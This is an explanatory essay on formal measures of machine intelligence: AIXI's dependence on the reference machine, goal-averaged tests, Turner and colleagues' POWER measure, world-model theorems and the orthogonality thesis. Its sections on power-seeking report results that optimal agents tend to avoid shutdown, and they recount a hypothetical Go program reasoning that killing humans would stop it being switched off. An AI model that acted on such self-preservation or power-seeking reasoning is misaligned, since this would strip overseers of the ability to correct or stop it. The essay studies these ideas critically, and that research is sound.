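If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, AIXI considers $\nu$ a hundred times as probable as $\xi$, so it is about 99% sure that any action will send it to hell. As long as it does nothing, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations, so after a thousand idle rounds AIXI is still about 99% sure.

Before each round, AIXI compares the reward it expects from acting with the reward it expects from continuing to do nothing. The expected reward from acting is at most 0.0099, because the 99% possibility gives no reward and the other gives at most 1. AIXI therefore does nothing if it expects more than 0.01 from continuing to do nothing. It would act only if it expected almost no reward otherwise.

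A predictor doesn't get stuck like this because it sees the next symbol regardless of what it guessed. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what other actions would have led to. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore states that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

The effect can be severe even in a simple task. Suppose AIXI earns a reward for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI follows the dogma and does worse than random guessing, which would get half the bits right. But AIXI succeeds if it cares only about the next reward, because a threat about later rounds makes no difference to it.

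AIXI could escape the effects of a bad reference machine if it explored more. Leike and Hutter describe an agent called BayesExp that explores deliberately. Its average performance eventually approaches the best still available to it, whichever reference machine it uses. But it has to try actions that it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous, and it may get caught in a trap from which the best remaining outcome is poor.

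### From the worst score to the best

The dogmatic prior can bring AIXI's score close to the minimum even when the tester uses an ordinary machine. An agent that minimises reward as skilfully as AIXI maximises it would get the lowest possible score. No program can carry out that agent's policy in full, but one can store enough of its first moves that the remaining rewards hardly matter. Leike and Hutter make this stored copy the dogma, so AIXI follows it and scores almost as low as any agent can.

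Conversely, the tester can weight the score by the dogmatic prior. Doing nothing then scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, and the tester can get the same result for any other policy that a program can carry out. Doing nothing earns no more in $\nu$ than in the ordinary blend, but it ranks near the top because the other policies now earn so little.

Leike and Hutter also find a machine on which every agent ties if only the first $m$ rounds count. With two possible actions, each program on this machine starts with $m$ extra bits, one for each round. A 0 leaves the agent's action unchanged, and a 1 swaps it for the other. Every pattern of swaps has equal weight, so every sequence of actions has the same expected reward. This resembles the tie in the no-free-lunch theorem, although the weights still come from program lengths. The machine is strange because it has no programs of $m$ bits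 or fewer, and the tie disappears if the agent's lifetime is extended without changing the machine.

### Why dropping the weights doesn't help

Comparing agents one environment at a time, without weights, would avoid the need to choose a machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the earlier example with three tasks, agents A and B were not Pareto optimal because of agent C.

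When all computable environments are included, every policy is Pareto optimal, even doing nothing. Suppose a rival beats the do-nothing agent in some environment. Then, after some history, the rival acts and the do-nothing agent doesn't. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that does nothing at that moment and 0 forever to any other. The rival scores lower there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment. Every policy has buddy environments, and they are always computable because a program needs to store only a finite history and one action.

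The choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking of any two agents that would act differently after some history both can reach. One buddy environment rewards the first agent's choice after that history and punishes the second's, and another does the opposite. A machine that gives nearly all the weight to one of these environments ranks the agent rewarded there higher.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual practice in the mathematics of program length, which is to accept only theorems that hold for every universal machine. This can work well. For example, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concedes that it has replaced an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine, and then proves a result about similarities between agents and their environments that holds for every machine. But if we accept only rankings that hold for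 every machine, we can't rank any two agents whose behaviour differs in this way.

### Excluding strange machines

The machines in these proofs are contrived, so an obvious reply is to ban them. Legg and Hutter had already suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine. They expect that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and say that their ranking of simple agents isn't very sensitive to natural choices of machine. The 2015 results don't contradict this, but nobody has proved it. It is more plausible when comparing the simple learner with Deep Blue than when comparing two specialists, such as Deep Blue and the sequence predictor.

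Another proposal is to require short translations between the chosen machine and some standard one. Leike and Hutter work out what this would exclude. For the machine on which every agent ties, ordinary programs need $m$ extra bits, so a lifetime of a million rounds requires a million-bit translation, which any sensible limit would rule out. On the dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon=0.01$, ordinary programs need only 7 extra bits. The translation in the other direction has to describe the dogma, which could take very many bits for a complicated policy but takes only a few for "do nothing", so only a very strict limit would exclude a machine with that dogma. Leike and Hutter also point out that someone still has to choose the standard machine.

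Müller tried to find a natural reference machine mathematically. The bad machine can imitate the nice one easily, but the nice machine needs a million bits to imitate the bad one, so unnatural machines may be the ones that are hard to imitate. Müller imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine. After each bit, the machine responds to further input as some other machine would, so the process is a random walk among machines. The walk can get from the bad machine to the nice one in one step, but getting back requires about a million random bits to come out right. If the share of time the walk spends at each machine converged in the long run, those shares could serve as natural weights.

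A random walk among all possible reference machines has no settled long-run share of time for each machine. Müller constructs an endless chain of machines in which the probability of moving from one to the next quickly approaches 1. A walk that enters the chain may never leave, somewhat as a computer virus keeps making slightly altered copies of itself. Some smaller sets of machines do have settled shares, but someone has to choose which set to use.

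Müller concludes that every similar attempt must fail, because the things a program describes can always be renamed. For example, a description of a gas could list the particles' positions before their velocities or after them. Each order gives a different string for the same gas, possibly with a different complexity, and there is no purely mathematical reason to prefer either. People can still choose a machine for other reasons, as Hibbard does with his numerical programming language. But Legg and Hutter based their measure on computation partly so that it wouldn't depend on a particular culture or species the way ordinary intelligence tests do. Choosing a language because it resembles our physical surroundings brings back some of that dependence.

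*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) averages over reference machines instead of choosing one. If all universal machines are included, this produces the same class of priors as choosing machines one at a time, so the average still depends on how much weight each machine gets. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would settle on because they expect others to do the same. People could still write programs in their preferred languages, but they would count the translation as part of their background knowledge. Researchers could then compare results on one scale, but the ranking would depend just as much on the machine they agreed to use.

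### Many machines, many kinds of intelligence

In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) suggest that dependence on the machine could be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, for instance, one could choose a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. They also propose using only machines on which swapping rewards and punishments never changes an environment's complexity, but they show that any machine can be modified to meet this condition.

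Accepting this reply means giving up the claim to a single scale. "A is more intelligent than B" becomes incomplete until someone names the machine, much as "A is fitter than B" is incomplete without a test, such as a sprint or a marathon. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) show in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* that, under mild conditions, any weighted average over environments equals performance in one particular environment, up to a constant factor. Choosing a machine is therefore equivalent to choosing one very elaborate test. If every machine measures a kind of intelligence, then doing nothing counts as intelligent under the dogmatic machine, so even someone who accepts many kinds of intelligence needs a reason to reject some machines.

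Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, goes further. He argues that the score is highly subjective because it treats intelligence as a property of software alone, when success also depends on the body that runs the software and on the environment. He would assess all three together, and call system A more adaptable than system B if A completes every task that B does and others as well. This comparison needs no weights, but it can't rank two systems if each completes a task that the other can't. The theory of AIXI has nevertheless continued to develop, and Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) present it in a 500-page textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, as a formal account of acting intelligently in an unknown environment.

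### What voting changes

The elections Alexander proposes don't use program lengths, so they need no reference machine. They also guarantee that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, which many pairwise comparisons don't.

Counting wins also avoids a strange result that averages allow. Suppose half the weight is on environments whose first observation is an even number and half on those where it is odd. A team of two agents acts as its first member if the number is even and as its second if odd.

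| | Even | Odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Agent B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Agent C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Agent D | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Team of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Team of C and D | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

A and B each have twice the average performance of either C or D, yet the team of A and B does worse than the team of C and D in every environment. Alexander proves that this can't happen in the elections. If A beats C and B beats D, the team of A and B beats the team of C and D.

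Under any voting rule of this kind, either the even environments or the odd ones decide every election, and the others have no influence. A team like this therefore always ties with one of its own members. The ultrafilter determines which half decides. Alexander considers this dependence a strength because each ultrafilter might measure a different type of intelligence. He also notes that a contrived reference machine could similarly make the Legg-Hutter score neglect the odd environments.

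## Averaging over goals the agent is told

Changing the reference machine can reverse a Legg-Hutter ranking because the machine sets how much each possible world counts, and the agent starts without knowing which world it is in. Another kind of test keeps a single world, which the agent can get to know, and varies only the goal. The tester tells the agent each goal at the start and averages the results. Researchers use the term "goal-conditioned" for an agent that takes the goal as an input. Such a test can separate good agents from bad ones even if it weights every possible goal equally.

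### A lift with three buttons

Suppose an agent in a lift presses one button and gets out at one of three floors. Each floor is worth 0 or 1, so there are eight possible goals. We can write each goal as a string, so 011 means floor 1 is worth 0 and floors 2 and 3 are worth 1. All eight goals have equal weight.

| Goal | Doesn't know the goal, always picks floor 1 | Knows the goal, correct map | Knows the goal, map swaps floors 2 and 3 |
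|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 7/8 | 1/2 |

An agent that doesn't know the goal averages 1/2 whatever it does, because each floor is worth 1 in four of the eight goals. An agent that knows the goal and the buttons fails only when every floor is worth nothing. The agent in the last column presses the button for floor 3 when it wants floor 2, and vice versa, and it chooses at random between equally good floors. On 010 it aims for floor 2 and gets out at floor 3. On 011 the mistake does no harm because floors 2 and 3 are both worth 1.

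The agents in the last two columns are told the same goals, so the gap between 7/8 and 1/2 comes entirely from what they know about the lift. The agent with the correct map does at least as well on every goal and better on four, so it ranks higher under any positive weights, not just equal ones. The no-free-lunch tie doesn't arise here, because the agent knows the value of every floor before it moves, whereas a searcher has to discover the values.

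By coincidence, an agent with the swapped map scores the same as one that doesn't know the goal. An agent that is wrong about all three buttons averages 5/16, which is worse than not knowing the goal, because it picks a good floor and then goes to a different one. How an agent breaks ties also matters a little. With the swapped map, an agent that always broke ties in favor of floor 1 would average 5/8, and one that always broke them against floor 1 would average 3/8. An agent that hears the goal but pursues one of its own averages 1/2, however well it knows the buttons.

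These results assume that the world is fixed. There are six ways to connect three buttons to three floors. An agent with one unchanging belief about the wiring averages 7/8 in the world where that belief is right, 1/2 in the three worlds where two buttons are swapped, and 5/16 in the two where every button is wrong. If the six worlds have equal weight, its average is 1/2, so knowing the goal no longer helps. The agent can do better only by finding out which world it is in. One unscored trial ride would raise the average to 3/4, and two would raise it to 7/8. Averaging over worlds as well as goals therefore measures how well an agent finds things out, whereas an average over goals alone measures what it knows about one world.

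### Knowledge and options

The score also depends on how many options the agent has, so a low score could mean either that the agent lacks knowledge or that it has few options. If floor 3 is out of service, an agent with perfect knowledge fails whenever floors 1 and 2 are both worth nothing, so it averages 3/4. If only one button works, it averages 1/2, the same as the agent with the swapped map and three working buttons.

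Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure the options separately. Some researchers had argued that highly intelligent agents would seek power whatever their goals, and others had replied that this projects human instincts onto machines. To make the dispute precise, Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The POWER of a state $s$ is

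$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, which gives each state a number, and $\mathcal D$ is the probability distribution that $R$ is drawn from. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest expected discounted reward that any policy can collect from $s$ onwards, with discount factor $\gamma$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In the lift example, if the agent stays on the floor it chooses, the starting position has a POWER of 7/8 for every $\gamma$. If rewards are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, and a state that offers a choice between two places to stay has a POWER of 2/3.

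Turner and colleagues built this measure to show that, in worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. For agents that maximise their long-run average reward, this usually means avoiding shutdown, since a machine that is switched off stays in one state. In Pac-Man, for example, being eaten leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes. The proofs cover only perfect agents in finite worlds, and Turner and colleagues caution that the results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Moving towards the more powerful state also isn't always best. In one of their examples, a move leads to a POWER of 3/4 instead of 2/3 but is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

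POWER assumes a perfect agent, so it doesn't measure how much a real agent knows. An appendix to the same paper replaces the perfect policy with the best one the agent knows about. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning ticket in a lottery, but people who don't know which ticket that is can't really win at will. In their main example, an agent has an astronomical number of possible actions and five final states, two of which can each be reached by only one particular action. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random averages 1/2. One that knows how to reach only the three easy states averages 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five averages 5/6.

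These three agents start from the same place, so the differences between their scores reflect only what they know. A tester can also start all agents from the same place, or can compare each agent's result with the best possible result from its position. Neither method works perfectly in a long test, because the options an agent has later may be partly its own achievement, for example if it found a key or earned money.

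### What success at many goals requires

Knowing which button leads where is a very simple model of a world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve many multi-step goals must have a much more detailed one. The paper responds to an old dispute in AI, in which the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that agents can behave intelligently without ever learning an explicit representation of it.

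Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of the probability $p$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, for every state and action. They assume a world with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the probabilities never change and every state can be reached from every other. The agent always sees the current state and never acts at random. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal could be either to carry out a repair step by step or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

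The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate $\hat p$ of each probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

If $\delta=0.2$ and the true probability is 0.5, the error is at most about 0.08 for goals of depth 101 and 0.008 for goals of depth 10,001. The guarantee is weak for rare events. With the same $\delta$ and a depth of 101, the permitted error for an event with a probability of 0.001 is 0.005, so the agent may know almost nothing about it.

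The proof treats each goal as a bet on how often an action succeeds. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup 70% of the time. The tester gives the robot a goal it can achieve either by pressing a red button and then succeeding at most $r$ times in 100 attempts, or by pressing a blue button and then succeeding more than $r$ times. A competent robot presses blue when $r is small and red when $r$ is large. It switches at about $r = 70$, which tells the tester how reliable the gripper is. With $n$ attempts, the tester needs only about $n$ such goals for each transition, rather than every goal of that depth.

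Goals that are only one step away reveal much less. In the lift, a good choice shows that the agent knows which button is most likely to reach a floor, but the agent might choose the same button whether it worked 90% or 40% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, the probabilities cannot be usefully narrowed down from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals.

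They also tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience. When goals called for up to ten attempts at a transition, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents and 0.066 for the most experienced. With up to 600 attempts, the errors fell to 0.155 and 0.031. Longer goals reduced the error only slightly for the least experienced agents, presumably because those agents knew little about the world. The method still worked even though every agent failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption.

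However, these agents already planned with an explicit model, although the recovery method did not use it. The experiment therefore shows that a tester can extract a model from an agent's choices, but not that agents trained without a model acquire one. The theorem covers both kinds of agent, but it shows only that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the probabilities, not that the agent plans with them. Researchers also use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that they apply it to video generators and learned simulators, among other things, and that even a policy can count as containing a model implicitly.

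### From every goal to the average goal

Richens and colleagues' theorem requires competence at every goal, which a high average doesn't guarantee. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version for averages that also covers agents that act partly at random. It gives equal weight to every transition and every threshold $r$. If an agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible by an average fraction $\bar\delta$, then, for one choice of a constant in the proof, the average error of the recovered model is at most about

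$$\frac{1.73}{\sqrt n}+1.5\,\bar\delta,$$

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With 10,000 attempts per bet and an average shortfall of 2%, the error is below about 0.05. The reason is that bad bets are expensive. Backing the wrong side of a 60–40 bet costs a third of the achievable success, and backing the wrong side of a 90–10 bet costs eight ninths. An agent with a low average shortfall can't make many such mistakes.

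This is the best evidence that an average over goals can carry information about an agent. But as Nayebi points out, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between situations that the goals never test, so the list of goals still determines which knowledge counts.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that can't see the full state of the world. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the proof's goals test the agent only on its opening bet. After that, it can make the required attempts by moving at random, since there is no time limit. It may even achieve a goal without realising it. The theorem can fail if the goals instead refer to what the agent observes. When every state looks the same, the best policies for such goals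 don't depend on how the world works, so nothing about the world can be inferred from them.

Richens and colleagues conclude that pursuing new goals in the same world also requires strictly less knowledge than adapting to changes in the world. Suppose a warning lamp and a bell always come on together. An agent can achieve any goal involving them if it knows which actions set them off, even if it doesn't know whether the lamp triggers the bell or the bell triggers the lamp. But if somebody disconnects one of them, the agent needs to know which one triggers the other.

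### Goals nobody has

A uniform average over all goals gives most of its weight to goals that no person would have. A house with 30 light switches has about a billion possible arrangements of lights. A goal drawn at random labels each arrangement 0 or 1 as if by a coin toss, so an arbitrary set of about half the arrangements would satisfy it. People have goals like "only the porch light on".

These strange goals are also too easy. In 1,023 cases out of 1,024, an agent that knows how to produce just ten of the arrangements will find one worth 1. An expert that can produce all billion beats it by less than 0.001 on average. If each goal instead values a single arrangement, the expert always succeeds and the agent that knows ten succeeds about once in a hundred million attempts. The expert ranks higher both times, but the choice of goals determines whether its extra knowledge barely affects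 its score or accounts for almost all of it.

Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, addresses the same choice in practice. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent practises in a world without rewards, then receives a reward function and must act on it at once. Researchers judge the agent by its average performance on a set of such tasks, but they usually don't know the tasks in advance. Ollivier considers several distributions of goals for training. The first gives each state an independent reward, the second favours similar rewards in related states, and others reward only one or a few target states. Ollivier recommends mixing them to improve the chance of covering the real tasks. Training only on the first two kinds, which spread rewards over every state, tends to make the agent describe goals using too narrow a set of features.

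### Goals too long to state

A random goal for the house takes about a billion bits to write down, one for each arrangement, so no tester could state it in a conversation. Shorter messages can still help. If the tester in the lift example can send only one yes-or-no signal, the highest possible average is 3/4. The tester can achieve this by signalling whether floor 1 is worth 1, so that the agent goes there if it is and to floor 2 if it isn't. With two signals the tester can name the best floor, and an agent with a correct map averages 7/8 again. But then the tester has chosen the floor, so the test no longer shows whether the agent could have chosen it.

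Practical agents face a similar limit because they compress each reward function into a short list of numbers, which gives some different goals the same description. Ollivier proves that the best an agent can do for goals that share a description is to maximize the average of their reward functions. The agent is like the host who can't ask whether a guest wants tea or coffee, except that the host now knows which group the guest belongs to. An agent that understands the world perfectly may therefore still get a low score because the description left out something important.

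### How outcomes are divided up

Equal weights also depend on what counts as one outcome. Suppose each floor in the lift example comes in 100 equally likely versions, which differ only in the picture hanging in the corridor, and each version is independently worth 0 or 1. The agent chooses the floor but not the picture. Each floor is now worth close to 1/2 on average, so an agent with perfect knowledge of the buttons averages only about 0.54, down from 0.875, even though the lift and the agent are the same. As the tester adds more details that the agent can't control, the agent's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero.

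Details that an agent can control have the opposite effect, and they can reverse a ranking. Suppose one robot understands only the kitchen controls and can produce three outcomes: kettle on, oven on or both off. Another understands only the garden controls and can open or close a gate. Across all goals that value each outcome at 0 or 1, the kitchen robot averages 7/8 and the garden robot 3/4. The garden robot can also turn a sprinkler on and off. If the tester counts that as part of the outcome, the garden robot can produce four outcomes instead of two, and its average rises to 15/16, above the kitchen robot's.

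Turner and colleagues partly solve the related problem that POWER depends on the distribution of rewards. For example, a distribution that rewards only the "game over" screen gives that screen the most POWER. They therefore consider every way of shuffling the rewards among the states, and compare how many of the resulting distributions give each of two states more POWER than the other. If one state offers a copy of all the other's useful options, it has more POWER under at least as many distributions as the other does. They acknowledge that some shuffles may be likelier than others. The method also keeps the list of states fixed, so it can't determine whether the sprinkler belongs on the list.

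Goals that give similar values to similar outcomes reduce the problem of irrelevant detail. If all 100 versions of a floor are worth the same, the agent with the correct map averages 7/8 again. Someone still has to define "similar". Ollivier's smooth distribution bases the definition on recorded experience, favouring similar rewards for states that follow one another in the data. The definition then depends on how the data collector moved through the world rather than on the tester's opinion.

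## Capability, values and the orthogonality thesis

In the lift example, an agent that knew the buttons perfectly still got a low score if it ignored the tester's goal and pursued its own. Whether such a score can measure ability depends on how separate ability and goals are. The orthogonality thesis is the best-known claim that they are separate.

### Bostrom's thesis

Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The orthogonality thesis is that nearly every point on the graph represents a possible agent, so a highly intelligent machine could want only to make paperclips, or to count the grains of sand on a particular island.

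Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He distinguishes this from being reasonable. In an example from Derek Parfit, a man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning how to move all his suffering to Tuesdays.

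Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. An agent has a goal only if the goal is connected to its decisions, and making that connection may take some intelligence. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which agents are possible, so it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent machine the goal they wanted.

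Arbital's online reference page *Orthogonality Thesis* sets out the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the thesis, which has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that, for any given goal, there is a possible agent that has it. The strong form adds that the agent needn't be any more complicated or less efficient than the goal itself requires. Arbital supports this with a thought experiment in which aliens pay people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, so a mind that simply wanted paperclips shouldn't either. The thesis doesn't cover goals that no agent could achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

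### Is the thesis true by definition?

A goal-averaged definition of intelligence seems to prove the thesis without any evidence:

1. Intelligence is skill at achieving whatever goal is supplied.
2. Any goal can be supplied.
3. So any goal can go with any level of intelligence.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) comes close to this argument. It describes intelligence as accepting a goal and optimising within it, and cites orthogonality as a reason to treat wisdom as a separate property. But if intelligence is defined as accepting any goal, its independence from goals simply follows from the definition.

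Arbital rejects this reading and says the thesis is meant to be true in practice. It also says the strong form would be false if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only with a defect that stopped it from noticing how pointless they are and also limited its intelligence. People making paperclips for money would not have this defect, so they could be better at making them than any agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake.

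Another error in the three-step argument is to treat the goal a tester supplies as the goal the agent has. Suppose an engineer takes the lift agent that averages 7/8 and permanently sets its goal to floor 1. The agent keeps its correct map and always reaches floor 1, but it now ignores the tester's goals, so its average falls to 1/2. By this measure, changing the agent's goal has made it less intelligent, contrary to the thesis.

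Legg and Hutter's score has the same problem. If an agent's "goal" means whatever its environment rewards, the orthogonality thesis is trivial, because almost anything is rewarded in some environment. If it means what the agent itself pursues, the thesis is false near the top of the scale. An agent that gave up much reward to make paperclips would rank lower, so all agents that score close to AIXI, the top scorer, must behave as if they wanted reward.

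Intelligence can instead be measured on a separate scale for each goal. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* points out that Legg and Hutter's method works just as easily with a general utility function as with rewards. A version of AIXI that maximizes paperclips then ranks highest on the paperclip scale, and one that maximizes staples ranks highest on the staple scale. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong similarly uses AIXI as a theoretical example of a superintelligent agent that could have essentially any goal, and argues that physically possible agents could too.

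This supports the weak form, at least for ideal agents. But the separate scales have no common unit. If one agent achieves 90% of the best possible result on paperclips and another achieves 90% on staples, they aren't necessarily equally intelligent, since one product may be much easier to make. To say that two agents with different goals are equally intelligent, we need a way to compare them that doesn't depend on either goal.

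### Does an agent divide into a goal and everything else?

A satellite navigation system stores its goal, the destination, separately from its map. Any destination can be combined with a good map or a bad one, and changing the destination doesn't change the map. If all agents were built like this, we could measure intelligence by ignoring an agent's goal and testing the rest of the system.

Arbital's version of the orthogonality thesis allows that some agent designs cannot have some goals. AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI, can have only goals about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, and an engineer would struggle to give it a goal about how many diamonds exist. The thesis requires only that some other design could have that goal.

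Taylor, whose remark about paperclips and staples opened this line of criticism of Legg and Hutter, doubts that capability and values can be separated so neatly in agents in general. Her "obliqueness thesis" is that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values without making all agents' values converge. She therefore rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and the opposite view, that all sufficiently intelligent minds end up with the same goals.

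One of her arguments is that beliefs and values can stand in for each other. Suppose someone buys flood insurance. They may think that a flood has a 1% chance of happening and would do 1,000 units of harm, or that it has a 10% chance and would do 100 units. The expected harm is 10 either way, so the purchase doesn't reveal which. More generally, an agent that maximises expected utility chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

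$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w),$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability it gives to world $w$ and $U(a,w)$ is the utility of taking action $a$ there. Doubling the probability of some worlds and halving the utilities in them leaves every choice the same, after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone where the beliefs end and the values begin. Greater intelligence should change beliefs, so Taylor doubts that the values could stay untouched.

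She regards this as one of her weaker arguments, and it shows only that an observer can't find the dividing line, not that the agent has none. Her argument from changing concepts is better. People state their goals in terms of what they think exists. Someone who lives to please the rain god will need a new goal, or a new interpretation of the old one, after learning that rain has natural causes. Learning has changed the goal, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory general rule for translating old goals into new concepts.

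An agent may also have no goal written down anywhere. In a small example from Taylor, an agent stores a number for how good each situation is. From the start it can go left or right, and it then stays where it went. The numbers for left and right can be anything, but the number for the start has to equal the higher of the two. Trying to give the agent a new goal by changing only the number for the start would make its numbers inconsistent, which could lead to wasteful behaviour in a larger world.

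*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values in living things. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", and it calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic for this reason. Bostrom partly agrees, since he would expect even an evolved space alien to have motives to do with food, injury or offspring. But he argues that an artificial mind need not care about any of these things, and facts about evolved creatures can't show otherwise.

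### Goals that help or hinder intelligence

Some goals hinder intelligence. Taylor mentions an agent that wants to die as quickly as possible, and a very impatient one that never gathers resources for later use. Other goals may help. An agent that likes to build varied and interesting structures is more likely to come across unfamiliar physics than one that only stacks identical bricks.

Taylor interprets the strong form of orthogonality as the claim that an agent's program should be about as long as the program for its intelligence plus the program for its goal. But the two programs may share parts. If the intelligence takes 1,000 bits, the goal takes 100, and 20 of those bits serve both purposes, the whole agent takes 1,080 bits instead of 1,100. If agents arose from random program code, this agent would be about a million times as common as an equally intelligent one whose 100-bit goal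 shared no bits with its intelligence.

Real agents come from training and competition, not random code. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that competition favours goals whose pursuit involves becoming more intelligent, keeping options open and learning about the world. It concludes that if agents' goals converge on anything, they will converge on intelligence itself, not human morality or paperclips.

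Arbital answers arguments of this kind by saying that a paperclip maker doesn't need curiosity as a final goal. It can see that science leads to more paperclips, so it will do as much science as a curious agent would. This answer works for an agent that already plans well and looks far ahead, but less well for one that is still developing and may not yet know that research is useful. Curiosity would give such an agent a reason to explore before it could work out the benefits.

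None of this refutes Bostrom, who claimed only that the combinations are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for moving from this claim to the much stronger one that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a claim in between, that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or any other particular thing. This could be true even if intelligence and goals were correlated, as long as the correlation was far from perfect.

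### Would an intelligent agent question its goal?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that "intelligence" has two meanings in this debate. Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal, and they count Legg and Hutter's definition as an example. General intelligence, which people have, includes the ability to step back and ask what matters. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

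Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence. But Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and they argue that this should include thinking about ethics. They imagine a vastly improved Go-playing program. People who worry about such machines suppose it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can reason about things so far outside the game couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

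Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a paperclip maximiser could consider switching to another goal, such as protecting ecosystems, but would probably reject the idea. It would judge both goals by the number of paperclips that result, and switching would normally mean fewer paperclips. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser changes its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it does. The maximiser then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

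Häggström adds that intelligence includes not believing false things, so a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then "keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal" is also false, and a superintelligent Go player would see that. This reply depends on what "better" means. If it refers to moral facts that hold for everyone, a very intelligent machine might discover them, and Häggström leaves some of these questions unsettled. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could still be true in that case, because a machine could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty people use to grasp moral facts.

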